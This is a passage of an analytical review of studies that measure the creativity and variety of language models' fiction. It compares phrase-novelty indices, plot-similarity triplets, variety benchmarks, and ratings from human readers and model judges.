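Saakyan and colleagues found that more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context in the OLMo models' passages. They found no such link in the human passages. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a tendency similar to the OLMo models', but the sample was too small to confirm it. For each of the four models, the odds that an expression was judged creative were only 50% to 59% of the odds for human expressions, although the human passages came from *New Yorker* fiction, which is a demanding comparison.

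The Creativity Index did somewhat better in a different test. Saakyan and colleagues used 450 comparisons in which expert writers chose between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model. The experts tended to prefer the passage with the higher index. GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted their choices slightly better, and adding the index did not improve the prediction.

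Even this modest success may have little to do with creativity. Every pair contained one human text and one machine text, and Lu and colleagues had already shown that the index is good at distinguishing the two. If the experts generally preferred the human imitations, any detector of machine writing would predict their preferences. Researchers found a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and readers' creativity ratings.

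### Plots, nonsense and missing text

The sentence would score the same if the aunt kept a bicycle at the end of the garden instead of a glacier, provided the new phrases weren't in the corpus. Phrase matching doesn't measure how strange an idea is. An entirely new story told in familiar phrases could score lower than an old plot retold in fresh wording. Paraphrase matching helps only a little, because models tend to repeat whole plots and it compares only short passages.

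Text can also avoid overlap with existing writing by being nonsense. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised OLMo-7B's temperature from 0.5 to 2, its originality score kept rising while the quality of its writing collapsed. They take the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is a reasonable remedy, but it makes the result depend on a model judge, whose quality scores for stories correlated with people's at 0.53.

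Davydov and colleagues tried to exclude nonsense by keeping only correct answers, but one of their examples suggests that this is hard. SmolLM2 was asked what happens to someone who swallows gum. Before further training, it replied that swallowing gum is not harmful, an answer very close to the training text. After further training, it warned of a blocked digestive system. The second answer got a much better novelty score, and the researchers counted it as correct, although the reference answer was that the gum passes through.

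Finally, a phrase can look new because the text it came from is missing from the corpus. Lu and colleagues could not fairly score GPT-4 against RedPajama, because GPT-4 was trained on more recent web pages and on private data. The same problem applies to any model whose developer keeps its training data secret.

To solve this, they had three other models, Gemma, Llama 3 and Mixtral, write a new reference corpus by continuing 150,000 sentences from RedPajama. Against this corpus, human novels had an index 30% higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's phrases resembled those models' phrases more than the novelists' phrases did. But the comparison no longer measures copying from people, because a model could share its phrasing with other models without having taken a sentence from anyone.

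## Similarity between stories from the same model

A model could copy no phrases from the web and still write much the same story each time. Measures that score one story at a time can't detect this. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station, and had it write the ending 100 times. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's endings, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. A bakery is mentioned as a landmark in 16 endings.

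The stories being compared also have to be written from the same prompt. If a model writes about a shipwreck for one user and a divorce for another, the variety may come entirely from the users' prompts.

### Choosing the closer story

Thennal D K and Hans Ole Hatzel compared whole plots using triplets in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026). A triplet has a reference story and two candidates, all for the same prompt, and an annotator picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. This is easier than rating creativity from 1 to 5, because two people can agree on which story is closer without agreeing on what a 4 means. The annotators considered themes, events and outcomes, and ignored style, setting, names and length. By these rules, a story about a quarrel over rations on a ship to America shares a theme with one about a friendship over rations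 on a flight to Mars, although their outcomes are opposite.

The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post prompts and others reply with stories. Thennal and Hatzel chose 44 prompts, with two human stories for each. Every story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes, and the two writers had posted within 15 minutes of each other. This gave the second writer little chance to read the first story and deliberately write something different. Doing so would have made people look more varied than they are. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories for every prompt.

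Two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them, where guessing would give 50%. The full comparison had 53,240 triplets, so Thennal and Hatzel also tried three automatic methods:

- GPT-5 read the three stories and chose (81% agreement with the annotators).
- GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and a program compared embeddings of the summaries (82%).
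- A small model learned to imitate GPT-5's choices (77%).

These rates are close to the annotators' agreement with each other. But all three methods depend on GPT-5, so they may all miss the same things.

### How often the same model wins

The table shows the results from the summaries and embeddings for every triplet in which the reference and only one of the two candidates are by Gemini. If Gemini's stories were no more similar to each other than to other stories, the Gemini candidate would be closer to the reference half the time.

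| Reference by | Candidate by | How often the candidate won |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | The same model | Mostly 80–90% (Kimi K2.5: 73.9%) |
| Any model | A person | 9.2–16.8% |
| A person | Another person | 30.8% |

The first two rows suggest that stories from the same model are similar to one another, and that stories from different models resemble one another more than they resemble stories by people. The human annotators saw the same pattern. When the reference story was by one model and the candidates were by a different model and a person, they chose the model's story as more similar 91% of the time.

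More surprisingly, the last row shows that a model's story was usually closer to a human story than a second human story was. The second human story was closer less than a third of the time. If people's stories were merely varied, it might have been closer about half the time.

### Close to everyone's story

There is a possible geometric explanation. Suppose the stories that people write for one prompt are points spread evenly around a circle, with similar plots close together. The centre is one radius from every point on the circle, while two random points are on average 4/π, or about 1.27, radii apart. Two random points are less than one radius apart only if the angle between them is under 60 degrees, which happens a third of the time. So for any human story, a story at the centre is closer than a randomly chosen human story two-thirds of the time.

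If a model writes all its stories near the centre, any two of them are close together, while a human story is a full radius away. When the reference is one of the model's stories, annotators will therefore usually pick a candidate from the same model over a human one. When the reference is human and both candidates come from models, the candidates are about equally far from it, so the choice should be hard. The annotators agreed on only 73% of these triplets, although there were just 11.

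The one-third predicted for a circle is close to the measured 30.8% only by luck. Plots differ in more than two dimensions, and the prediction for a sphere would be one-quarter.

Thennal and Hatzel call the story at the centre a "mean" narrative and think that larger and more heavily trained models come closer to it. For each of three groups of models, they had GPT-5 judge whether a model's story or another human story was closer to a given human story, and kept only its most confident choices. It chose the human story 6.8% of the time against the strongest models, 21.6% against mid-sized ones and 50.0% against three versions of a small model, OLMo 3 7B. The small model's stories also resembled each other, but they apparently clustered away from the centre, no closer to a given human story than another human story was.

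Annotators tested this part of the argument on only 11 triplets, each with a human reference, one human candidate and one model candidate, and chose the model's story in 8. Choosing at random would give 8 or more about one time in nine, so the finding depends on the automatic methods. A story can also end up at the centre simply by following the prompt closely and adding little, because the prompt is what all the human stories have in common.

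A high creativity score for one story is limited evidence that a model is creative, because the reader may be praising a competent version of a plot that the model writes every time. Xu and colleagues suggest that user studies disagree about whether models are as creative as people because a story may seem novel to someone who has read few of the model's stories and banal to someone who has read many. A researcher would want to read several more of the model's stories before calling it creative.

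### Training, temperature and asking for something different

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different stages of training, so Thennal and Hatzel could look for the stage at which its stories become alike. After the first stage of assistant training, in which the model imitates example answers, OLMo's own candidate won 62.6% of the time, the lowest figure for any model. The next stage teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers, and the last uses reinforcement learning. Stories from these two later versions were more alike, both within each version and between the two. This fits the drop in vocabulary that Schapiro and colleagues found when they compared models' word lists before and after assistant training. But the version from before any assistant training couldn't write coherent stories, so nobody knows how varied its plots would have been.

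Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped only the first version, lowering its own candidate's win rate from 99.2% to 76.9%. The two later versions hardly changed. One likely reason is that the later training makes the model very sure of its next word. If "left" has a probability of 0.99 and "right" 0.01 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature only raises "left" to 0.9999. Thennal and Hatzel didn't try temperatures above 1, where the effect might be larger but the prose might suffer. Even the first version's stories were still rarely closer to a human story than to another model's.

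They also asked the models directly for variety. The models in each group took turns, and each saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and was told to write something as different as possible. The models' own candidates won less often, but their stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

This result is limited evidence because a triplet shows only which candidate is closer, not by how much. If the instruction had made the models' stories much more varied, but still less varied than people's, many of the choices would have stayed the same.

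### Counting repeated plot elements

Xu and colleagues measured repetition within a story, piece by piece. They cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each cut, a model read the story so far and wrote 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checked whether each continuation contained a plot development like the one in a later segment of the original. The share that did is the echo rate, p. The score of segment i, which they call Sui Generis ("of its own kind"), is a weighted average over the earlier cuts j:

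score = Σ 0.9ʲ × (−ln pⱼ)/Σ 0.9ʲ

Suppose the fourth segment of a detective story reveals that the dead driver was the detective's son. This twist appears in 2 of the 20 continuations (10%) that start after the first segment, in 5 (25%) after the second and in 10 (50%) after the third. The values of −ln p are 2.30, 1.39 and 0.69, and the weights are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so the score, which is the weighted average, is 1.52. Continuations that start earlier have more weight because a development that a model can guess from the opening is less surprising.

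Human-written stories, 50 from Reddit and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, scored much higher than those GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same prompts. The two models also wrote similar stories. When GPT-4 supplied the continuations for Llama's stories, their scores rose by only 0.6 points on the summaries and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, while human stories scored over 6 points higher than Llama's.

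Readers' ratings give the score some support. Four people rated how surprising they found 159 segments of Llama's stories, and their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the score. Each rater's correlation with the average of the other three was lower, at 0.38 to 0.49. But the method is expensive. Scoring a 500-word story with ten segments takes 910 calls to a model and costs about $7.

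The size of the gap between people and models is harder to interpret. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a segment that no continuation echoes needs a substitute value. In a published example, several segments score exactly 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so Xu and colleagues apparently replaced zero with one in a million. A segment with one echo in 20 continuations scores only 3.0, more than 10 points lower, so a story's average mostly reflects how often its segments had no echoes. The result therefore depends on how many continuations the researcher collects. In one test, GPT-4 built a story by writing 100 versions of each segment and keeping the most unusual one. With 20 continuations per cut, the story scored as high as human ones, but with 100 it scored 6.4 points lower than the human story for the same prompt.

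A more basic problem with the comparison is that Xu and colleagues scored both models' stories and people's stories against models' continuations. A high human score therefore shows that models seldom predict what a person will write, but not that people differ from one another, since a hundred people could all have written the same twist that no model produced. The triplets are better evidence because they compare human stories with other human stories.

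### Variety in short answers

Two benchmarks measure variety across many kinds of open-ended requests, but stories are only a small part of them. They cover more models than the story studies do, but their results may not apply to stories, since a model that always suggests the same car may still write different stories.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, collected 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and sampled ten answers to each from 20 models. A classifier groups answers that are equivalent, meaning that a user who has seen one would gain little from the other. Two stories with the same plot and different names count as one. The first score is the number of groups. The second, called utility, also includes quality:

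utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × qᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and p = 0.8 is the chance that a user asks for another answer. The quality of answer i, qᵢ, is on a scale from 1 to 10, or 0 if the answer repeats an earlier one. If only the first and fourth of ten answers are new, and each has a quality of 8, the utility is 0.224 × (8 + 0.512 × 8), or about 2.7.

GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. These counts may be too low by one, because NoveltyBench's *Leaderboard* lists 3.88 and 2.76 for the same models but gives the same utility scores. The lower counts probably started at zero, which doesn't affect the order of the models.

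Smaller models often gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 different answers, compared with 3.20 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the smaller model's utility was lower (2.81 compared with 3.39), so much of its variety consisted of poor answers. Schapiro and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own set of models, where those with higher exam scores tended to show less variety on Hivemind (r = −0.59). The correlation between exam scores and NoveltyBench utility was −0.32, too weak to rule out chance with so few models. The word tests failed to predict results on either of these variety benchmarks.

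The term "hivemind" comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests from real users and calculated the average cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. For answers from the same model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

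Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 needs a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11, as a reference point, but acknowledged that it is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for different ideas, which leaves some convergence to explain, but much of the 0.8 similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

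The repetition persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics, and the average similarity between metaphors from the same model was 0.805. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river. People's answers may be just as narrow, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online workers to check, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

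They also found that better prompts help somewhat. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Zhang and colleagues had more success by asking for another answer while the earlier ones were still in the conversation. With this method, three leading models roughly matched the variety of eight people. Thennal and Hatzel got a far worse result from a similar instruction, presumably because it is harder to think of a different plot than to name a different car.

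### One model against many people

All of these comparisons set one model against a group of people. The eight people in NoveltyBench were among its authors, and nearly every human story in the triplets could be by a different person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably give the same answer, while a population will name many cars. A novelist who wrote two stories for the same prompt might also return to the same themes. If creativity is a trait of an individual writer, the fair comparison is between one model and one person, but none of these studies collected several stories from one person for the same prompt.

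The similarity between models partly answers this objection, because ten models are also a group, and their stories were still much closer to one another than to people's. But the models learned from much of the same text, and three of them are versions of one model, so they are less independent than strangers on Reddit and may be more comparable to people who took the same writing course.

Memory also complicates the comparison with people. A person writing a second story remembers the first and will usually avoid repeating it, but a model in a new chat has no record of its earlier stories. Sampling a model in separate chats is therefore like testing a writer who forgets each story after finishing it, and people might also write similar stories under that condition. Thennal and Hatzel still found the stories alike when they let the model see its earlier ones, which is closer to a person's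 situation.

To find out whether a magazine would fill up with similar submissions, researchers should compare the model's stories with stories by many different people, because thousands of users may prompt the same model, and each would otherwise have written something different. Testing whether a model's stories vary as much as one person's requires several stories by each of a few dozen people, all for the same prompt, to put into triplets alongside the model's.

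## Human readers and model judges

Calling a story creative because its ideas are far apart or its phrases are new implies that readers would agree. Researchers therefore check automatic measures against people's ratings, but the results depend heavily on who the readers are and how many rate each story. Language models can rate stories much more cheaply, but so far they have been poor substitutes for readers of fiction, and they often favour stories by other models.

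### How people rate creativity

The standard method is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Several experts rate each piece of work independently, often from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings. The experts get no list of criteria and rely on their knowledge of the field. If they agree without conferring, researchers take this as a sign that they are responding to something in the work. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* that such ratings also predict people's real-world creative achievements. The drawback, according to Johnson and colleagues, is that nobody can say what the judges rewarded, because they never state their criteria.

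A rubric makes the criteria explicit. Zedelius (2019) tested one for creative writing that scores imagery, voice and originality separately. Other researchers give experts a set of pass/fail questions, such as the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) explains that this test doesn't suit very short fiction because it was designed for professionally edited stories of at least about 1,000 words, and some of its questions concern things that very short stories don't contain. Experts can still disagree when the questions are explicit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a kappa of about 0.40 for their verdicts on originality and 0.27 for coherence.

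Raters should also not know who wrote a story, because people judge writing differently when they think a machine produced it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges chose between unlabeled passages written by people and by models, and had to explain each choice.

The number of raters matters as much as the method, because ordinary readers give reliable ratings only when many of them are averaged. Johnson and colleagues used ratings of stories titled "2305" or "Execution" from earlier research by Kaufman and colleagues. A typical expert's ratings correlated at 0.78 with the average of all ten experts, but a typical novice's correlated at only 0.37 with the average of 108 novices. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between any two experts and 0.13 between any two novices. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two novices has a reliability of only 0.23, while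 the average of all 108 has a reliability of 0.94.

### Experts and non-experts

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas), the comparison of 60 people with 60 models mentioned earlier, also collected ratings from experts, non-experts and model judges. The writers had to use three given words in a story of up to five sentences and avoid the obvious plot, such as stamping a letter and sending it. The experts were two graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing. The non-experts were 96 online workers, five of whom rated each story, and the model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. All of them rated creativity from 1 to 5 and guessed whether a person or an AI had written the story.

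| Raters | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of models' stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts and non-experts came to opposite conclusions, each by more than a point. To find out why, Ismayilzada and colleagues used six features of the stories to predict each group's ratings. Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose meaning was further from that of the others written for the same three words (standardised slope 0.56). Non-experts and model judges gave these stories lower ratings (−0.32 and −0.58) and gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words (0.37 and 0.42). Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that elaborate language gives untrained readers an illusion of creativity.

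That may be right, but the analysis can't establish it. The models' stories were longer than people's and more alike, so both features also indicate whether a person or a model wrote a story. If non-experts preferred the models' stories for some other reason, such as their polish, a count of different words would still predict their ratings. Repeating the analysis on the models' stories alone would help separate the two explanations.

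The experts had also read far more of the stories. Each expert rated all 431, while the non-experts covered 273 between them and must have rated about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. A reader who has seen that phrase 33 times will be less impressed by it than one who has seen it once, which fits Xu and colleagues' explanation for the conflicting user studies. So the gap between the groups may come from how many stories they had read rather than from expertise.

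The non-experts' comments seem inconsistent with their ratings. When they explained how they had identified the AI stories, they described them as wordy, formulaic and hard to read, and said the human stories were more enjoyable. They may not have been considering enjoyment when they rated creativity.

Readers with more training disagree with the public in the same way. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, while the general readers preferred the models' excerpts. The trained readers agreed with one another moderately (a kappa of 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08).

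Expertise seems to matter less when all the stories are by people. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which different kinds of raters ranked people's short stories in much the same order. Researchers therefore can't assume that raters who did well on human stories will also do well on models' stories.

### Two hundred longer stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) report the broadest test of automatic measures on recent models. They took 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 20 stories each from other prompts on the forum. The models' stories had to be 200 to 500 words long. A group of 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people outside universities, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities.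 A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated each of the same qualities in a new conversation, so that its rating of one could not influence its rating of another. Neither the volunteers nor the judge knew who had written each story.

The table shows the average ratings for six of the qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, models' stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, models' stories |
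|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers found the two sets about equally creative (p = 0.57). They rated the models' stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and, surprisingly, authenticity, defined as having a genuine and personal voice. With 11 comparisons, the result for authenticity (p = 0.025) could easily be due to chance. The judge rated the models' stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

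Tutone and colleagues also calculated seven automatic measures for every story:

- The Creativity Index, which is higher when fewer of a story's phrases occur on the web.
- Perplexity, which is how unpredictable a language model finds the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.
- A count of different words, adjusted for length.
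- The average semantic distance between the story's sentences.
- Three measures of how often the story repeats grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun.

None of these measures predicted readers' ratings well. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with rated creativity, and at no more than 0.11 with any of the other qualities. Less predictable stories got slightly lower ratings for almost everything, including effectiveness (−0.23). The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration, perhaps because detailed descriptions often use parallel sentences.

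The readers' ratings also have weaknesses. Each story got 2.21 ratings on average, and Tutone and colleagues don't report how closely the readers agreed. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. The models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore reading a language model's prose, which might have made the human and model stories seem more alike than they were.

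### When a judge gives full marks

The judge gave all 100 of the models' stories a 5 for creativity. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top of a scale and can't show differences between the things being scored. The judge's scores can't be correlated with readers' ratings, because the formula divides by the spread of the judge's scores, which is zero. They are also useless for comparing the five models, since all of them got full marks.

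For the human stories, the judge's scores varied a little, so Tutone and colleagues could compare them with the readers'. They used Kendall's tau-b, which is based on the order in which two raters put each pair of stories:

tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/√(pairs the readers ordered × pairs the judge ordered)

A judge that gives nearly every story the top mark can have a fairly low correlation with readers even if it puts no pair of stories in the wrong order. Suppose readers rank ten stories without ties, which gives 45 ordered pairs, and the judge gives the worst story a 4 and the rest a 5. The judge has ordered only the nine pairs that include the worst story, all of them correctly, so tau-b is 9/√(45 × 9), or about 0.45.

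The real judge's tau-b for creativity was 0.23. The human stories averaged 4.90, so most of them must have scored a 5, and this ceiling probably explains part of the low tau-b. But it doesn't explain the novelty results, where the judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 but no significant relation to readers' scores. Tau-b was 0.01 for surprise and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which is probably the easiest quality to see on the surface of a text.

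These are two separate faults, and the first may be easier to fix. A researcher could have the judge choose the better of two stories, so that it can't give both full marks. *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* reports that Llama 3 70B, an earlier model of the same size, did about as well as a human annotator at this kind of comparison.

### What model judges reward

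Tutone and colleagues compared the qualities that went with high creativity ratings from human readers and from a model judge. For readers, these were mainly novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. The judge also gave higher marks, even for originality and novelty, to stories with lower perplexity, so it apparently favored predictable stories.

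Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference for models' stories self-preference. Since none of the stories was by a Llama model, it is better described as a preference for text by language models in general. One possible cause is assistant training, which might teach a model both to write predictably and to prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this with 1,389 very short stories by models at different stages of training. The training made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges, so it is probably not the cause.

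Model judges do better on short answers. Laverghetta and colleagues asked two small models and 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. The models' originality ratings correlated at 0.60 and 0.67 with earlier ratings by trained engineers, and the people's correlated at 0.44. When shown three solutions with their ratings, the models reached correlations of 0.74 and 0.76, while the people stayed about the same, at 0.47.

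But the models seemed to be rating a single quality under several names. Besides originality, people and models rated how uncommon, how remote from everyday ideas and how clever each solution was. In people's ratings, these qualities correlated with one another and with originality at 0.45 to 0.67, which suggests they are related but different. Once the models had seen the examples, some of the correlations with originality in their ratings reached 0.99. The judges in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study showed the same problem with stories, as their ratings of creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. If a model judge rates some stories as both more surprising and more effective, the two ratings may therefore reflect a single opinion.

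People's and models' explanations also differed. People often compared a solution with others they knew of when they had seen no examples, and less often when they had. They also wrote more often than the models about how an idea felt to them, while the models' explanations were more formulaic and analytical.

Scorers trained on human ratings work better than prompted models. For short creativity tasks, *Using Poly-Encoders for Computationally Efficient Automated Creativity Assessment* (2026) cites correlations with people of 0.74 to 0.81 for trained scorers and 0.2 to 0.67 for a prompted GPT-4. There is less evidence on longer fiction, and it is less encouraging. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an automatic judge's scores for 15 long stories had a rank correlation with people's of 0.55 overall, but only 0.38 for style and creativity. *CLIN* (2026) tested seven model judges on short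 literary texts in Persian and found that they agreed with people about overall creativity considerably less when a model had written the text. This is a serious problem for measuring the creativity of models, because the judge has to score text that models wrote.

### Why DSI seemed to do so much better

Johnson and colleagues reported that DSI, the average semantic distance between a story's words, explained up to 72% of the variance in human creativity ratings. This result and Tutone and colleagues' 0.07 appear to conflict, but both could be right because the two studies differ in so many ways.

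| | DSI's 72% | The Creativity Index's 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure captures | Distance between words | Overlap with phrases on the web |
| Typical length | About 70 words | 200 to 500 words for the models' stories |
| Prompts | The same seven for every writer | A different one for each story |
| Ratings per story | Four | 2.21 on average |
| Unit of comparison | What a writer's seven stories have in common | A single story |

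The last row accounts for much of the gap, since DSI explained at most 37% of the variance for single stories in the same study. Story length may account for more of it, since DSI's correlation with ratings was only 0.09 on the longest stories, about the same as the Creativity Index's. Johnson and colleagues ruled out a flaw in how DSI handles long texts. They suggest that readers of longer stories care about more than distance, but this explanation remains untested.

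They did test whether the raters' expertise affected DSI's correlations with ratings of people's stories, and found no reliable difference. The small number of ratings in the newer study is a more likely explanation. If Tutone and colleagues' readers agreed with each other only as much as the novices who rated "2305" and "Execution", an average of 2.21 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.25. Even a measure that perfectly matched the opinion of readers in general would then correlate at only √0.25, or 0.5, with these averages. Correcting for this would raise the Creativity Index's correlation from 0.07 to about 0.14, still very low. So noisy ratings could hide a moderate relationship, but probably not a strong one.

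Tutone and colleagues also analysed the human stories separately and found little or no relation between the Creativity Index and readers' ratings, so the presence of models' stories doesn't explain the result. The effect of using 200 different prompts is unknown, but it could be large, because the average reader rated only about four stories and had no other responses to the same prompt to compare them with.

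The choice of measure may also matter, because DSI was not among the seven. The closest was the distance between sentences, which tended to be higher in stories that readers found less creative. But that measure treats each sentence as one point, so it could miss an odd combination of ideas within a sentence. Tutone and colleagues have published their stories and ratings, so a researcher could calculate DSI for all 200 stories without recruiting new readers. A correlation with the ratings of 0.3 or more would suggest that the choice of measure was important, while one near zero would point to the length, the prompts or the ratings.

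### Methods that disagree with one another

Automatic methods also give conflicting results. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the Creativity Index, perplexity, grammatical patterns and a model judge to film plots, practical problems and research papers, each split into a creative half and an uncreative half. (The first author is not the Lu who introduced the Creativity Index.) The Creativity Index clearly separated the two halves of the film plots (0.72 and 0.53) but not those of the practical problems (0.76 and 0.75). Perplexity was slightly higher for the uncreative plots, but the scores of the two halves overlapped so much that it was little use for telling them apart.

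For the film plots, however, "creative" meant that a person had written the plot and "uncreative" that a model had. Lu, Liu and colleagues based this on earlier findings that models' plots were less varied and had worse pacing. The film-plot test therefore shows which methods can detect human writing, and a method that rated a model's plot as creative would be marked wrong even if the plot was very creative. The researchers also checked the labels in all three collections by showing people pairs of examples, and people agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

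Lu, Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the distance between ideas instead of words, which would address a weakness that Johnson and colleagues admit in DSI. A model picked the five most distinct concepts in each text, and a program averaged the distances between them. The averages were 0.447 for 30 plots by humans and 0.421 for 30 by models, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few plots, this is not strong evidence against this approach.

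Their model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was unstable. It gave the same answer three times in a row only 40% of the time, and about 20% of its verdicts on practical problems contradicted each other when it was asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of conventional. Its accuracy on plots was 51%, which Lu, Liu and colleagues call close to guessing, but this is partly because they counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 150 human plots and none of the models' plots met that threshold. The judge's average scores were more informative, at 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the models', a gap of about one standard deviation.

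So this judge preferred human writing, while Tutone and colleagues' judge preferred models' writing. The two used different models, instructions and texts, any of which could explain the difference. Model judges commonly prefer models' text, but researchers should measure this preference in the judge they plan to use rather than assume a fixed correction.

### Describing a text without judging it

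A defender of automatic measures could reply that matching readers' taste is the wrong test. The Creativity Index measures how much of a story's wording is already on the web, which is a fact about the story whether or not readers care about it. Readers' tastes also differ, so a measure that agreed with Ismayilzada and colleagues' experts would have to disagree with their non-experts. A program also applies the same rule to every story, whereas human judges may get tired or become more lenient as they go.

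This is a good defence of the measures, but it means giving up the claim that they measure creativity. They also need a different kind of validation. Researchers would first have to check that each measure captures the narrower property in its description. For DSI, they could ask readers to rate how unrelated the ideas in a story are, rather than how creative it is, and compare those ratings with the scores. They could also edit stories and see how the scores change. If a fisherman finds a piano in his net instead of a boot, the story's DSI should go up, but if only his name changes, it should stay about the same. Both tests should use stories by models as well as by people, because a measure that works on one might fail on the other.

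The result should also hold under reasonable changes in how researchers calculate it, which is a problem for the Creativity Index. In one of Lu, Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the gap between human and model plots fell from 0.11 to 0.05 when they counted matches of 5 to 11 words instead of 5 to 7. People still scored higher, but a smaller difference, such as one between two models, might not hold. Researchers would need to show that models rank in the same order with other reference texts or embeddings, and when the stories are equally long.

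To support a claim about creativity from such a description, researchers would need several model-written stories for each prompt, rated by enough readers to establish how reliable the ratings are. Experts and ordinary readers should each read a similar number of stories, so that differences in taste aren't confused with differences in how much they read. The measure would then have to predict which of the *models'* stories readers found more creative. Predicting ratings across a mixture of human and machine stories is not enough, because a detector of machine writing might do that too.
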